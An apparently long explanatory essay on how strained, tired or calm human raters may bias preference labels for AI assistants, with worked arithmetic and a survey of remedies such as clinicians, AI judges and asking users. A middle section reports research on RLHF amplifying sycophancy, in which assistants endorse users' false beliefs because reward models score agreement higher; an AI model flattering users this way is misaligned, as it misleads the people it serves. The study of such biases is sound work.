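The hypothesis that strain affects ratings would be less plausible if raters' preferences on each kind of message stayed the same over months, after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and instructions. It would also be less plausible if individual raters' preferences didn't drift during a session, or if an ordinary change, such as a new rulebook, explained the drift. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they seldom identify the rater reliably and almost never record what he read beforehand, how long he had worked or whether he took breaks.

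The two researchers have also designed a pilot study, which would collect five replies to each of 200 messages from three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, saved at successive stages of its training. The pilot would test whether their measures of validation and redirection work, but it couldn't test how strain affects people, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training. They point out that an AI judge that favors unconditional validation could pass that preference on to another model without any human rater taking part.

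### From a shifted label to a changed assistant

Simple arithmetic shows how a shift would spread, and it applies to any bias that raters share. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

Let p be the chance that an unstrained rater prefers a reply Y, which offers long and unconditional comfort, to a reply Z, which comforts briefly and then makes a suggestion. Suppose that strained raters produce a fraction f of the labels, and that strain raises their chance of choosing Y by d. The average preference in the data is then

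(1 − f) × p + f × (p + d) = p + f × d

In one example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that one label in five comes from a strained rater (f = 0.2) who is 15 percentage points more likely to pick Y (d = 0.15). This raises the average share of labels for Y by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so an even split of 0.50 becomes 0.53.

The gap between the two scores in the reward model, which was zero for the even split, becomes

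ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

When developers train the assistant on these scores, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from the way it wrote before. Let λ be the strength of that penalty. With ideal training, a score gap between Y and Z multiplies the assistant's odds of writing Y instead of Z by exp(gap / λ). The extra gap of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds by

exp(0.12 / λ)

If λ is 1, the factor is about 1.13, which matches the shift in the raters' own odds (0.53 / 0.47), so the assistant reproduces the shift without enlarging it. If λ is 0.1, the factor is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. An assistant that would otherwise have written Y and Z equally often would now write Y about 77 times for every 23 times it wrote Z. With a weaker penalty, small differences in score have a larger effect on what the assistant writes, so a slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the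 replies. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the assistant chooses among a huge number of possible replies, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared shift

If strain made half of the affected raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer Y and the other half 15 points more likely to prefer Z, the average would stay at 0.50 and more labels would average out the noise. If strain pushes most of them towards Y, the average approaches 0.53, and collecting more labels won't correct it. With 1,000 independent labels on this pair, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the developer can hardly tell 0.53 from 0.50. With 100,000, it is about 0.16 points, and the developer can be confident of 0.53, which is the wrong number if the goal is to learn what rested raters prefer.

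Raters who work in the same office, for the same contractor and on the same material may also have similar moods on the same days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research to show what this costs. If N raters give one label each and work in groups of n, and ρ measures how strongly judgments within a group resemble each other, the labels are worth only as much as

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

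independent ones. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, this comes to 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48. The standard error rises to about 7 points, and a shift of 3 points disappears into it. The resemblance within groups doesn't change the expected shift, but it makes the shift much harder to detect.

Agreement rates don't help either, because strained raters who lean the same way agree with one another, just as calm ones do.

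### Evidence that training magnifies a shared bias

Nobody has traced the effect of a rater's mood through to an assistant's behavior, but researchers have studied how training passes on raters' preference for agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that gentle training makes an assistant agree with users' false beliefs more often if, among the replies it already tends to write, those that agree score higher on average than those that correct the user. Under their formulas, training on a given message changes little if the assistant almost always or almost never agrees. By the same reasoning, strained raters would have the most influence where an assistant sometimes comforts a user at length and sometimes doesn't.

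Shapira and colleagues also showed that how often raters prefer agreement can be a misleading guide to whether training will increase it. If the reward model fits the preferences exactly, the effect of gentle training depends on the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten (log odds of about 0.41), but in the tenth it is so bad that only 1% do (about −4.6). Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log odds are about −0.09, so gentle training would make the assistant agree slightly less. A few replies that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh a mild and common taste for comfort or agreement.

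Researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and collected 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of these messages. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each message and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies led to more endorsement on the messages where endorsement scored higher, and to less on the others, which were the majority. In a similar test at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found little change either way.

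These experiments began with finished reward models, so they don't show how the bias arose. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may choose whatever feels more supportive of the user, or may share the user's mistake. Factual questions also have right answers that a reward model can learn to recognise, but there is no such answer to someone's grief. The theory assumes unlimited labels and ideal training, so it can't predict how large the effect would be in a commercial assistant.

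Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest change to the scores that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief. A developer could in principle correct for strained raters in the same way, by subtracting about 0.12 from the scores of replies like Y. The developer would need software that reliably recognises unconditional comfort, and would need to know that 0.12 is the right amount.

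### If every rater is calm

The same formulas describe the cold-to-hot gap, with the sign reversed. Let p now be the chance that the upset user would choose Y over Z, and suppose that every rater is calm and undervalues Y by 10 percentage points. Then f is 1 and d is −0.10, so a true preference of 0.50 becomes 0.40 in the labels. The gap between the scores moves by

ln(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ −0.41

These figures are also only illustrative. Each calm rater errs by 10 points, less than the 15 points by which each strained rater shifted in the earlier example, but all the calm raters err, so the gap moves more than three times as far. With a penalty of 0.1, the odds of writing Y fall by a factor of about 58, and an assistant that would have written Y and Z equally often would write Y in less than 2% of replies.

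A 10-point error is plausible if raters resemble the people in the hunger experiments. Under the projection bias formula with a = 0.4, calm raters would make this error about a user who is evenly split between Y and Z while upset but would choose Y only about 27% of the time once calm. Whether upset users' preferences shift that much is unknown.

Both errors can occur in the same dataset, and then they partly cancel. Suppose 80% of the labels come from calm raters, who choose Y 40% of the time, and 20% from strained raters, who choose it 55% of the time. The average is

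0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.43

The upset user's own figure is 0.50, so including the strained raters brings the labels closer to what she wants in the moment. It takes them further from what she endorses the next day, if that is nearer 0.27. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat strain as distorting the preference a rater has when unstrained, which is a reasonable starting point for a developer who wants to serve considered standards. For a developer who wants to know what distressed users want at the time, the calm majority of raters may be the larger source of error.

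### Tired raters

The best recent measurements of raters tiring come from a much simpler task than rating AI replies. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students who were native Setswana speakers label 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks.

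The three students' agreement on tweet labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last. The largest drop, from 82 to 64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The students also began to give the same label to more tweets in a row, with runs averaging 1.4 to 1.5 tweets during training and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches. This trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a drift into autopilot, where people stop thinking about each tweet.

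Runs of that length aren't alarming in themselves. About 42% of the tweets in the finished dataset are negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive. If tweets in that mix arrived in random order, an attentive student would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels. The later runs are a little longer, but a batch with fewer positive tweets would also lengthen them. Runs of five or more labels also became more common in the same two students' work from the fifth batch onward. This fits the autopilot explanation better, though the mix of tweets could affect those runs too.

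The best predictor of disagreement was how far apart in time the students had labelled the same tweet. When all three did so within a minute, agreement was 98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 65. The later batches coincided with deadlines and exam preparation, and the students spread their work over more days. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that people who label a tweet at the same time share similar energy and similar standards. Or the students may have been sitting together and talking. The software hid their labels from one another, but near-perfect agreement on whether a tweet is negative or merely neutral is surprising for three people working alone. Working faster didn't explain the disagreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that change came early, while agreement was still high. Tweet length made hardly any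 difference.

Nobody measured how tired the students were, so fatigue is an inference from the pattern. If fatigue was the cause, it made the labels less consistent, and collecting more labels can average out that kind of error. If tired raters all leaned the same way, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to, they might agree as much as before. The students were also labelling the sentiment of a tweet rather than choosing between two replies to its author, so the study can't show whether fatigue makes a rater favour comfort, brevity or whichever reply appears first.

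Shared working conditions can still push labels in one direction. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people marked tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They marked 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. This difference of 7 points is more than twice the 3-point shift in the strained-rater example. Question order is different from mood, but it affects everyone who does the task in that order, so hiring more people to do it the same way wouldn't remove the effect.

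Studies of why raters disagree usually don't consider whether the raters are distressed or tired. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how the characteristics of raters and texts affect labels for offensive language, doesn't account for the rater's surroundings, the order of the items or whether raters agree with their own earlier labels. Comparing a rater's repeated labels for the same item would be especially useful for detecting a change of state, because only the rater's state and memory need differ between the two occasions. Without measurements to use, *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* simulated its raters and assumed that their performance fell by 2% or 4% at each level of fatigue. Choosing raters by their simulated mood and fatigue reduced errors, but the simulation can't show how much accuracy real raters lose.

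### Strain among content moderators

The evidence on distress is better for content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts that may break a platform's rules. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. On a ten-question measure of psychological distress, scored from 0 to 40, 24.4% were in the moderate-to-severe range, and about a third had scores that clinicians associate with depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored 4 to 5 points higher than those who saw it less often.

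An f of 0.2 would be about right if rankers of AI replies were as strained as these moderators, but that is a large assumption. Respondents to an earlier anonymous survey were worse off, with 34.6% in the moderate-to-severe range, but moderators who were suffering may have been more likely to answer it. The company survey is less open to that problem because 80% responded, though it covers only one employer. Neither survey followed people over time, so distress may partly reflect who takes these jobs or their lives outside work. Among moderators in the company survey who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

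*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a review of ways to protect people who test AI systems, reports that moderators on contracts often lack adequate health benefits, and that one had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Some moderators who could see a professional stayed away because they feared traumatising the professional with what they had seen. These conditions matter for the workers' sake, whether or not they affect the labels.

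None of this research measured how distress affects a moderator's judgments or involved choosing between replies to upset users. The surveys can suggest a value for f, but not the size or sign of d. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which moderators reported cynicism, desensitisation and detachment as well as intrusive thoughts. A rater who has become numb to other people's pain might find three paragraphs of comfort tedious and prefer the more direct reply. If so, strain would add to the calm raters' error instead of offsetting it, and the average preference for Y in the mixed example would fall below 0.40.

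## Attempts to make raters judge more accurately

A developer who suspects that raters misjudge upset users can change how the raters approach the task, hire clinicians, use a language model as the judge, or ask the users themselves. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but hardly any of the tests involved replies to people who were in a hot state when they wrote, so most of the results concern a related error.

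More than one kind of error is involved, and a remedy for one can leave the others alone. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat a rater who judges on other people's behalf as estimating a number he can't see, such as the share of a group who would object to a comment. If k raters each make an estimate and a researcher averages them, the expected squared error is

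μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the raters' average error, V is how much their errors vary around that average, and γ is how strongly different raters' errors correlate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of users in the 1 a.m. user's position want reply A, while raters guess 75% on average. If their guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points and γ is 0.1, one rater's typical error is 28 points. Averaging ten raters' guesses reduces the error to 22 points, and averaging a thousand only reduces it to 21. The hot-cold empathy gap is part of μ, so a remedy has to change the raters' average guess.

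### Asking raters to take another's view

The easiest way to change how raters judge is to give them an instruction. Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of a group, such as women, had judged toxic or not according to their own view. Other people then estimated the percentage of the group that would find each comment toxic. Their estimates were too low on average, and were less accurate when people estimated for a different gender from their own, especially when women estimated for men.

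The guesses err in the direction we'd expect from a cold-to-hot empathy gap, since people who aren't upset by a comment underestimate how many others are. But nobody measured emotions, and readers can also guess too low because they think other people are as hard to upset as they are. Either way, raters still made a systematic error when they knew they were judging for someone else.

Preparing raters beforehand may work better. Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling In Their Shoes*, found that workers labeling text as sexist or not disagreed with one another and with a consensus of experts, and that adding more workers didn't remove the disagreement. The researchers then gave some workers "cognitive empathy priming", a short psychological exercise meant to make people better at considering other people's perspectives. The primed workers' labels matched the expert consensus 8 to 20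 percentage points more often than those of unprimed workers. Language models trained further on the primed workers' labels also agreed with the experts about 16% better than models trained on ordinary labels. *Putting Yourself in Someone Else’s Shoes*, a talk on the same research, adds that primed workers agreed more with one another.

A gain of 8 to 20 points is large for so little effort, and it carried through to the trained models. But the experts in this study are not the women whom the sexist text is about. Kwon and colleagues report that their result holds after allowing for possible bias among the experts, though this doesn't replace asking those women. In the case of emotional support, the people who had asked for it agreed more with untrained crowd workers than with communication experts, so an exercise that moved crowd workers towards the experts might move them away from the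 person they were judging for.

Priming also addresses a different failure from the hot-cold gap. A man who misses that a joke is sexist may notice once he thinks about how a woman would hear it. A calm rater usually knows that the 1 a.m. user is angry but misjudges how much the anger changes what she wants, and thinking harder about her may not correct this.

### Imagining the state, or inducing it

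Nordgren's fatigue experiments are the closest laboratory test of whether thinking harder helps. Telling rested people to imagine being tired closed at most about a third of the gap in compassion.

Even cutting the bias by a third might matter for some choices. In the earlier example with invented values, a calm judge with a projection bias a of 0.4 picked reply A for the angry user about 45 times in 100, while she would pick it 95 times. If an instruction cut his bias by a third, to about 0.27, he would pick A about 70 times in 100, so he would favor the right reply but still be far too unsure of it. If the instruction cut his bias by only an eighth, which is about the most it achieved on the experiment's other measures, he would pick A about 55 times in 100. These estimates assume that an instruction changes predictions of wants as much as it changes compassion, which nobody has checked.

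Inducing the state, as the memory task did, has a larger effect, but doing this routinely with raters has several problems. The effect seems specific to the state, so a rater who gets messages from an exhausted mother, a jealous husband and a man craving a drink would need a different treatment for each. It may also wear off within minutes, as the effect of the ice water did. Fury and despair are harder to produce than tiredness, and it would be wrong for a company to put its workers through them. A developer could save messages from exhausted users for the end of a shift, when raters are tired anyway, but tired raters may also label less consistently.

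An induced state can also make people overestimate its influence, as the ice water seems to have done. And if a rater became as angry as the user, he would lose whatever advantage he had in judging what she will endorse when calm. *CyberSelf* (2026), which describes a virtual-reality system for emotional support, cites research by Grossmann and Kross in which people reasoned more wisely about others' problems than about their own, a pattern they called Solomon's paradox. A rater's distance from the quarrel makes him worse at guessing what the user wants in the moment, but it may help him judge what she will endorse when calm.

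None of these experiments had people choose between replies to an upset user after imagining or entering the user's state.

### Clinicians as judges

Clinicians have met many panicking or suicidal people, so they don't need to imagine one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest published attempt to use their judgment. The company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them helped to revise how ChatGPT answers people in distress. They wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated replies from different models, and advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with earlier models.

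| Subject of the conversation | Replies reviewed | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Replies that met OpenAI's standard in automated tests, before and after the update | Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
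| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 507 | 42% | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. But OpenAI used the same written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model and to track its performance. A model trained to follow a guide tends to score well on tests built from that guide, so the clinicians' figures are the better evidence.

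Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many replies were undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. If half were, clinicians would agree by chance 50% of the time, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If one in five were, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" and says that experts sometimes disagree about the best response.

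OpenAI set the standard by defining the harms and the ideal replies in its taxonomies, then had outside specialists review its definitions. The clinicians used their own judgment when they rated replies as desirable or not, but they were assessing whether a reply was safe and appropriate, not whether the user wanted it. OpenAI reports no ratings by the people who had these conversations.

Deferring to a psychiatrist's judgment is easy to defend for some users. One of OpenAI's examples is a reply to someone terrified that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It takes the fear seriously and then tells them that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Many people who have recovered from such an episode would probably be glad of that answer, even if they had wanted agreement at the time. A psychiatrist has much less authority over whether a woman should send an angry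 message to her partner, because that depends on a marriage the psychiatrist knows nothing about.

Another example is a reply to a user who would rather talk to an AI than to people. The assistant says it is glad the user enjoys the conversation but that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them. A clinician who worries about isolation may judge this exactly right, while a lonely person might feel politely turned away. The cancer nurses' answers about chemotherapy suggest that people familiar with suffering don't always predict accurately what the sufferer wants.

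In a related test, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that only becomes clear over time. The test covered everyday chats, but the feature was built for conversations about self-harm and harming others. The result is evidence that the feature didn't make ordinary conversations worse, but it doesn't show what people in danger thought of it.

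Clinicians are also expensive, so a developer might hope to teach ordinary raters to judge as clinicians do. Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowd workers nor averaging their answers closes the gap with experts, but their evidence on training is mixed. In one set of conversations, workers with an hour's training answered three questions about each reply. On whether a reply explored the writer's feelings, the workers agreed with the experts much less (a weighted kappa of 0.51) than the experts agreed with each other (0.74 to 0.84). On whether it expressed warmth or concern, the workers' agreement with the experts was 0.70, higher than the agreement between any two experts. So an hour may be enough to teach people to recognise warmth. Endorsement is probably harder to teach, since untrained readers often miss it and even trained counsellors disagreed about it.

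### Language models as raters

In the 2024 chatbot study, Svikhnushina and Pu found that GPT-4 came closer than human readers did to the participants' ratings of single conversations. GPT-4's ranking of whole chatbots was also closer to the participants' ranking (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.61 for the readers). Those participants were acting out assigned emotions, and researchers have since asked whether models keep this advantage with people describing their own lives.

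Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CAREBench* with 1,000 people's written accounts of their own recent emotional events. The writers rated how strong their positive and negative feelings were on seven-point scales. For each of 500 accounts, five strangers and six language models read the text, put themselves in the writer's place and rated the same feelings on the same scales. The table shows the size of their errors, where 0 is a perfect match with the writer's ratings.

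| Judge | Error on negative feelings | Error on positive feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.324 | 0.259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.251 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model | 0.251 | 0.246 |

Readers rated negative feelings as slightly weaker than the writers did, as the cold-to-hot gap predicts. But they rated the events as more urgent than the writers did. The writers were recalling events, so they may have been fairly calm themselves.

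Much of the models' advantage could come from being less erratic than any one person. The figure for readers is the error of a typical single reader. Suppose half of a reader's squared error is independent of other readers' errors. Averaging five readers would then cut the error on negative feelings from 0.324 to

√(0.0525 + 0.0525 / 5) ≈ 0.25

which is the same as GPT-5.2's. Amin and colleagues make the point more generally. In their data, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five people from the group itself, because a single person's answer is a noisy guide to what a group thinks. They also found less average error among the models than among human guessers, and some models guessed too high instead of too low.

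A developer can't assume that more deliberation improves a model's judgment. When Amin and colleagues turned on the models' reasoning modes, the estimates sometimes got worse. They suggest that a reasoning model shifts from estimating how many people would object to deciding whether the comment meets a definition of toxicity. Sun and colleagues found that when Claude or GPT-5.2 first wrote its own account of how the writer had seen the event, its error on negative feelings rose by about a fifth. The accounts tended to use exaggerated emotional language.

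How a developer words the question also affects a model's ratings. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, since updated with models from 2026) reports how eight models rated 270 everyday situations on 17 scales, such as how unpleasant each was and how much effort it took. In the main test, the prompt asked the model to imagine being in the situation. When the prompt instead described the same negative situations as happening to someone else, the models rated them as less unpleasant and less effortful, by amounts that varied from model to model.

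This looks like the hot-cold empathy gap, but it can't have the same cause, since a model isn't recalling a state it no longer feels. It may have learned the pattern from how people write about other people's troubles. The cause matters less to developers than the effect on ratings, because an AI judge normally receives a user's message as somebody else's. Developers could easily test rewording the prompt in the first person, but this might not make the scores more accurate, because the human participants in this research were also only imagining the situations.

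The models also placed different emotions further apart than people did and varied less in how they described any one emotion. The ratio of the distance between emotions to the variation within one was 1.29 for people and between 1.90 and 2.53 for the models, with two of the newest models at the top. Different models also agreed with one another more than different groups of people did. If a user's guilt is mixed with contempt for her partner, a model may therefore score replies as if her guilt were the usual kind, and a second model would probably make the same mistake. In the error formula, V is small and γ may be high, so polling several models adds little.

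A model's training labels also limit what it can learn. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' reports of their own emotions. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models scored about 0.3 on whether the speaker felt good or bad, and about 0 on how worked up the speaker was. How worked up someone is matters most for a hot state, and the listeners who rated students during exams also did worse at judging it. When the subject was personally important to the speaker, agreement on good or bad feelings rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A quarrel with a partner is personally important, so a model might detect that a user furious with her partner feels bad, but not how furious she is.

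Judging a reply is a different task from judging a feeling. On the questions about replies in Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the communication experts about as well as they agreed with each other (a median weighted kappa of 0.60 against 0.58). But a model that copies these experts probably also copies their distance from the support seekers. The model also did badly at judging whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions, which matters a great deal to someone upset. Its agreement with the experts on that question was only 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts.

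Amin and colleagues don't recommend using models for small or little-documented groups, or where people have a right to be consulted. Their method also estimates the average view of a group, so it can't identify a user who wants to be challenged when most people in her position want agreement.

### Asking the users

Only the user can say what she wants at 1 a.m. without guessing. *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents* describes a working system for asking users directly, built with a commercial chatbot that has more than 20,000 users. The system picks out messages relevant to a task, writes a question about each one, and records the user's answer while she is still in the conversation. It was used for product recommendation, so few users were likely to be furious, but the method doesn't depend on the subject.

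Sun and colleagues paid £4.20 for each writer's set of answers and £1.68 for each reader's, including platform fees. A panel of five readers therefore costs £8.40, twice as much as asking the writer. Asking an assistant's user one question should cost less than having a stranger write a story and fill in a questionnaire, because the user has already written her message.

A writer's answers to a few questions can also help whoever is judging her feelings. When Sun and colleagues gave Claude the writer's own ratings of the event, such as how much control she had felt, its error fell by about a tenth for negative feelings and a fifth for positive ones. The writer's explanation in her own words helped less. An assistant could ask an upset user one or two such rating questions during a conversation, which would give a rater or model better evidence than her prose.

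Asking users to judge a reply twice, once during the episode and once the next day, would help most with the hot-cold gap. A developer with both answers would not have to guess whether a rater was judging by what the user wanted in the moment or by what she wanted later. It may be possible to get some of the second answer during the episode by asking the user which reply she would want a friend in her position to receive. Grossmann and Kross found that people reasoned somewhat more wisely about their own problems when they viewed them from a distance. Whether the friend question would work is a guess from that research on reasoning, and nobody seems to have tried it on AI replies.

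Asking for ratings burdens someone who is already having a bad night. Clicking a thumbs-up button takes very little effort, but politeness or relief may inflate the ratings. Asking her to choose between two replies avoids that problem, but she has to read two when she wanted one, and one of them may be the furious message. Showing a second reply to someone who is thinking of suicide, just to collect data, would be indefensible, so this method is least usable in the conversations with the most at stake.

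Next-day questions lose people, and probably not at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users who sent an angry message regret it, that one in five of those answers a follow-up question, and that half of the satisfied users do. The developer would then see a regret rate of

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.20) ≈ 38%

and conclude that most users were happy with the outcome.

Privacy is a harder problem. To ask a user about last night's conversation, a company has to keep it, link it to her and contact her, and her partner may see a notification about her quarrel. A record of when she is most upset, and what she agrees to then, would also be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell her something. The company could avoid the notification by putting the question inside the old conversation, but it would then get no answers from users who never go back.

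However, a developer doesn't need users to rate everything. If 1,000 users in similar situations each choose between two replies, the share who prefer one is known to within about 3 percentage points. The developer could compare that share with the raters' choices on the same pairs, which would reveal an average error of 10 points, and then adjust the reward model's scores for messages of that kind. This would reduce μ, but the developer would have to adjust separately for the in-the-moment want and the considered standard, and someone would still have to choose between them.
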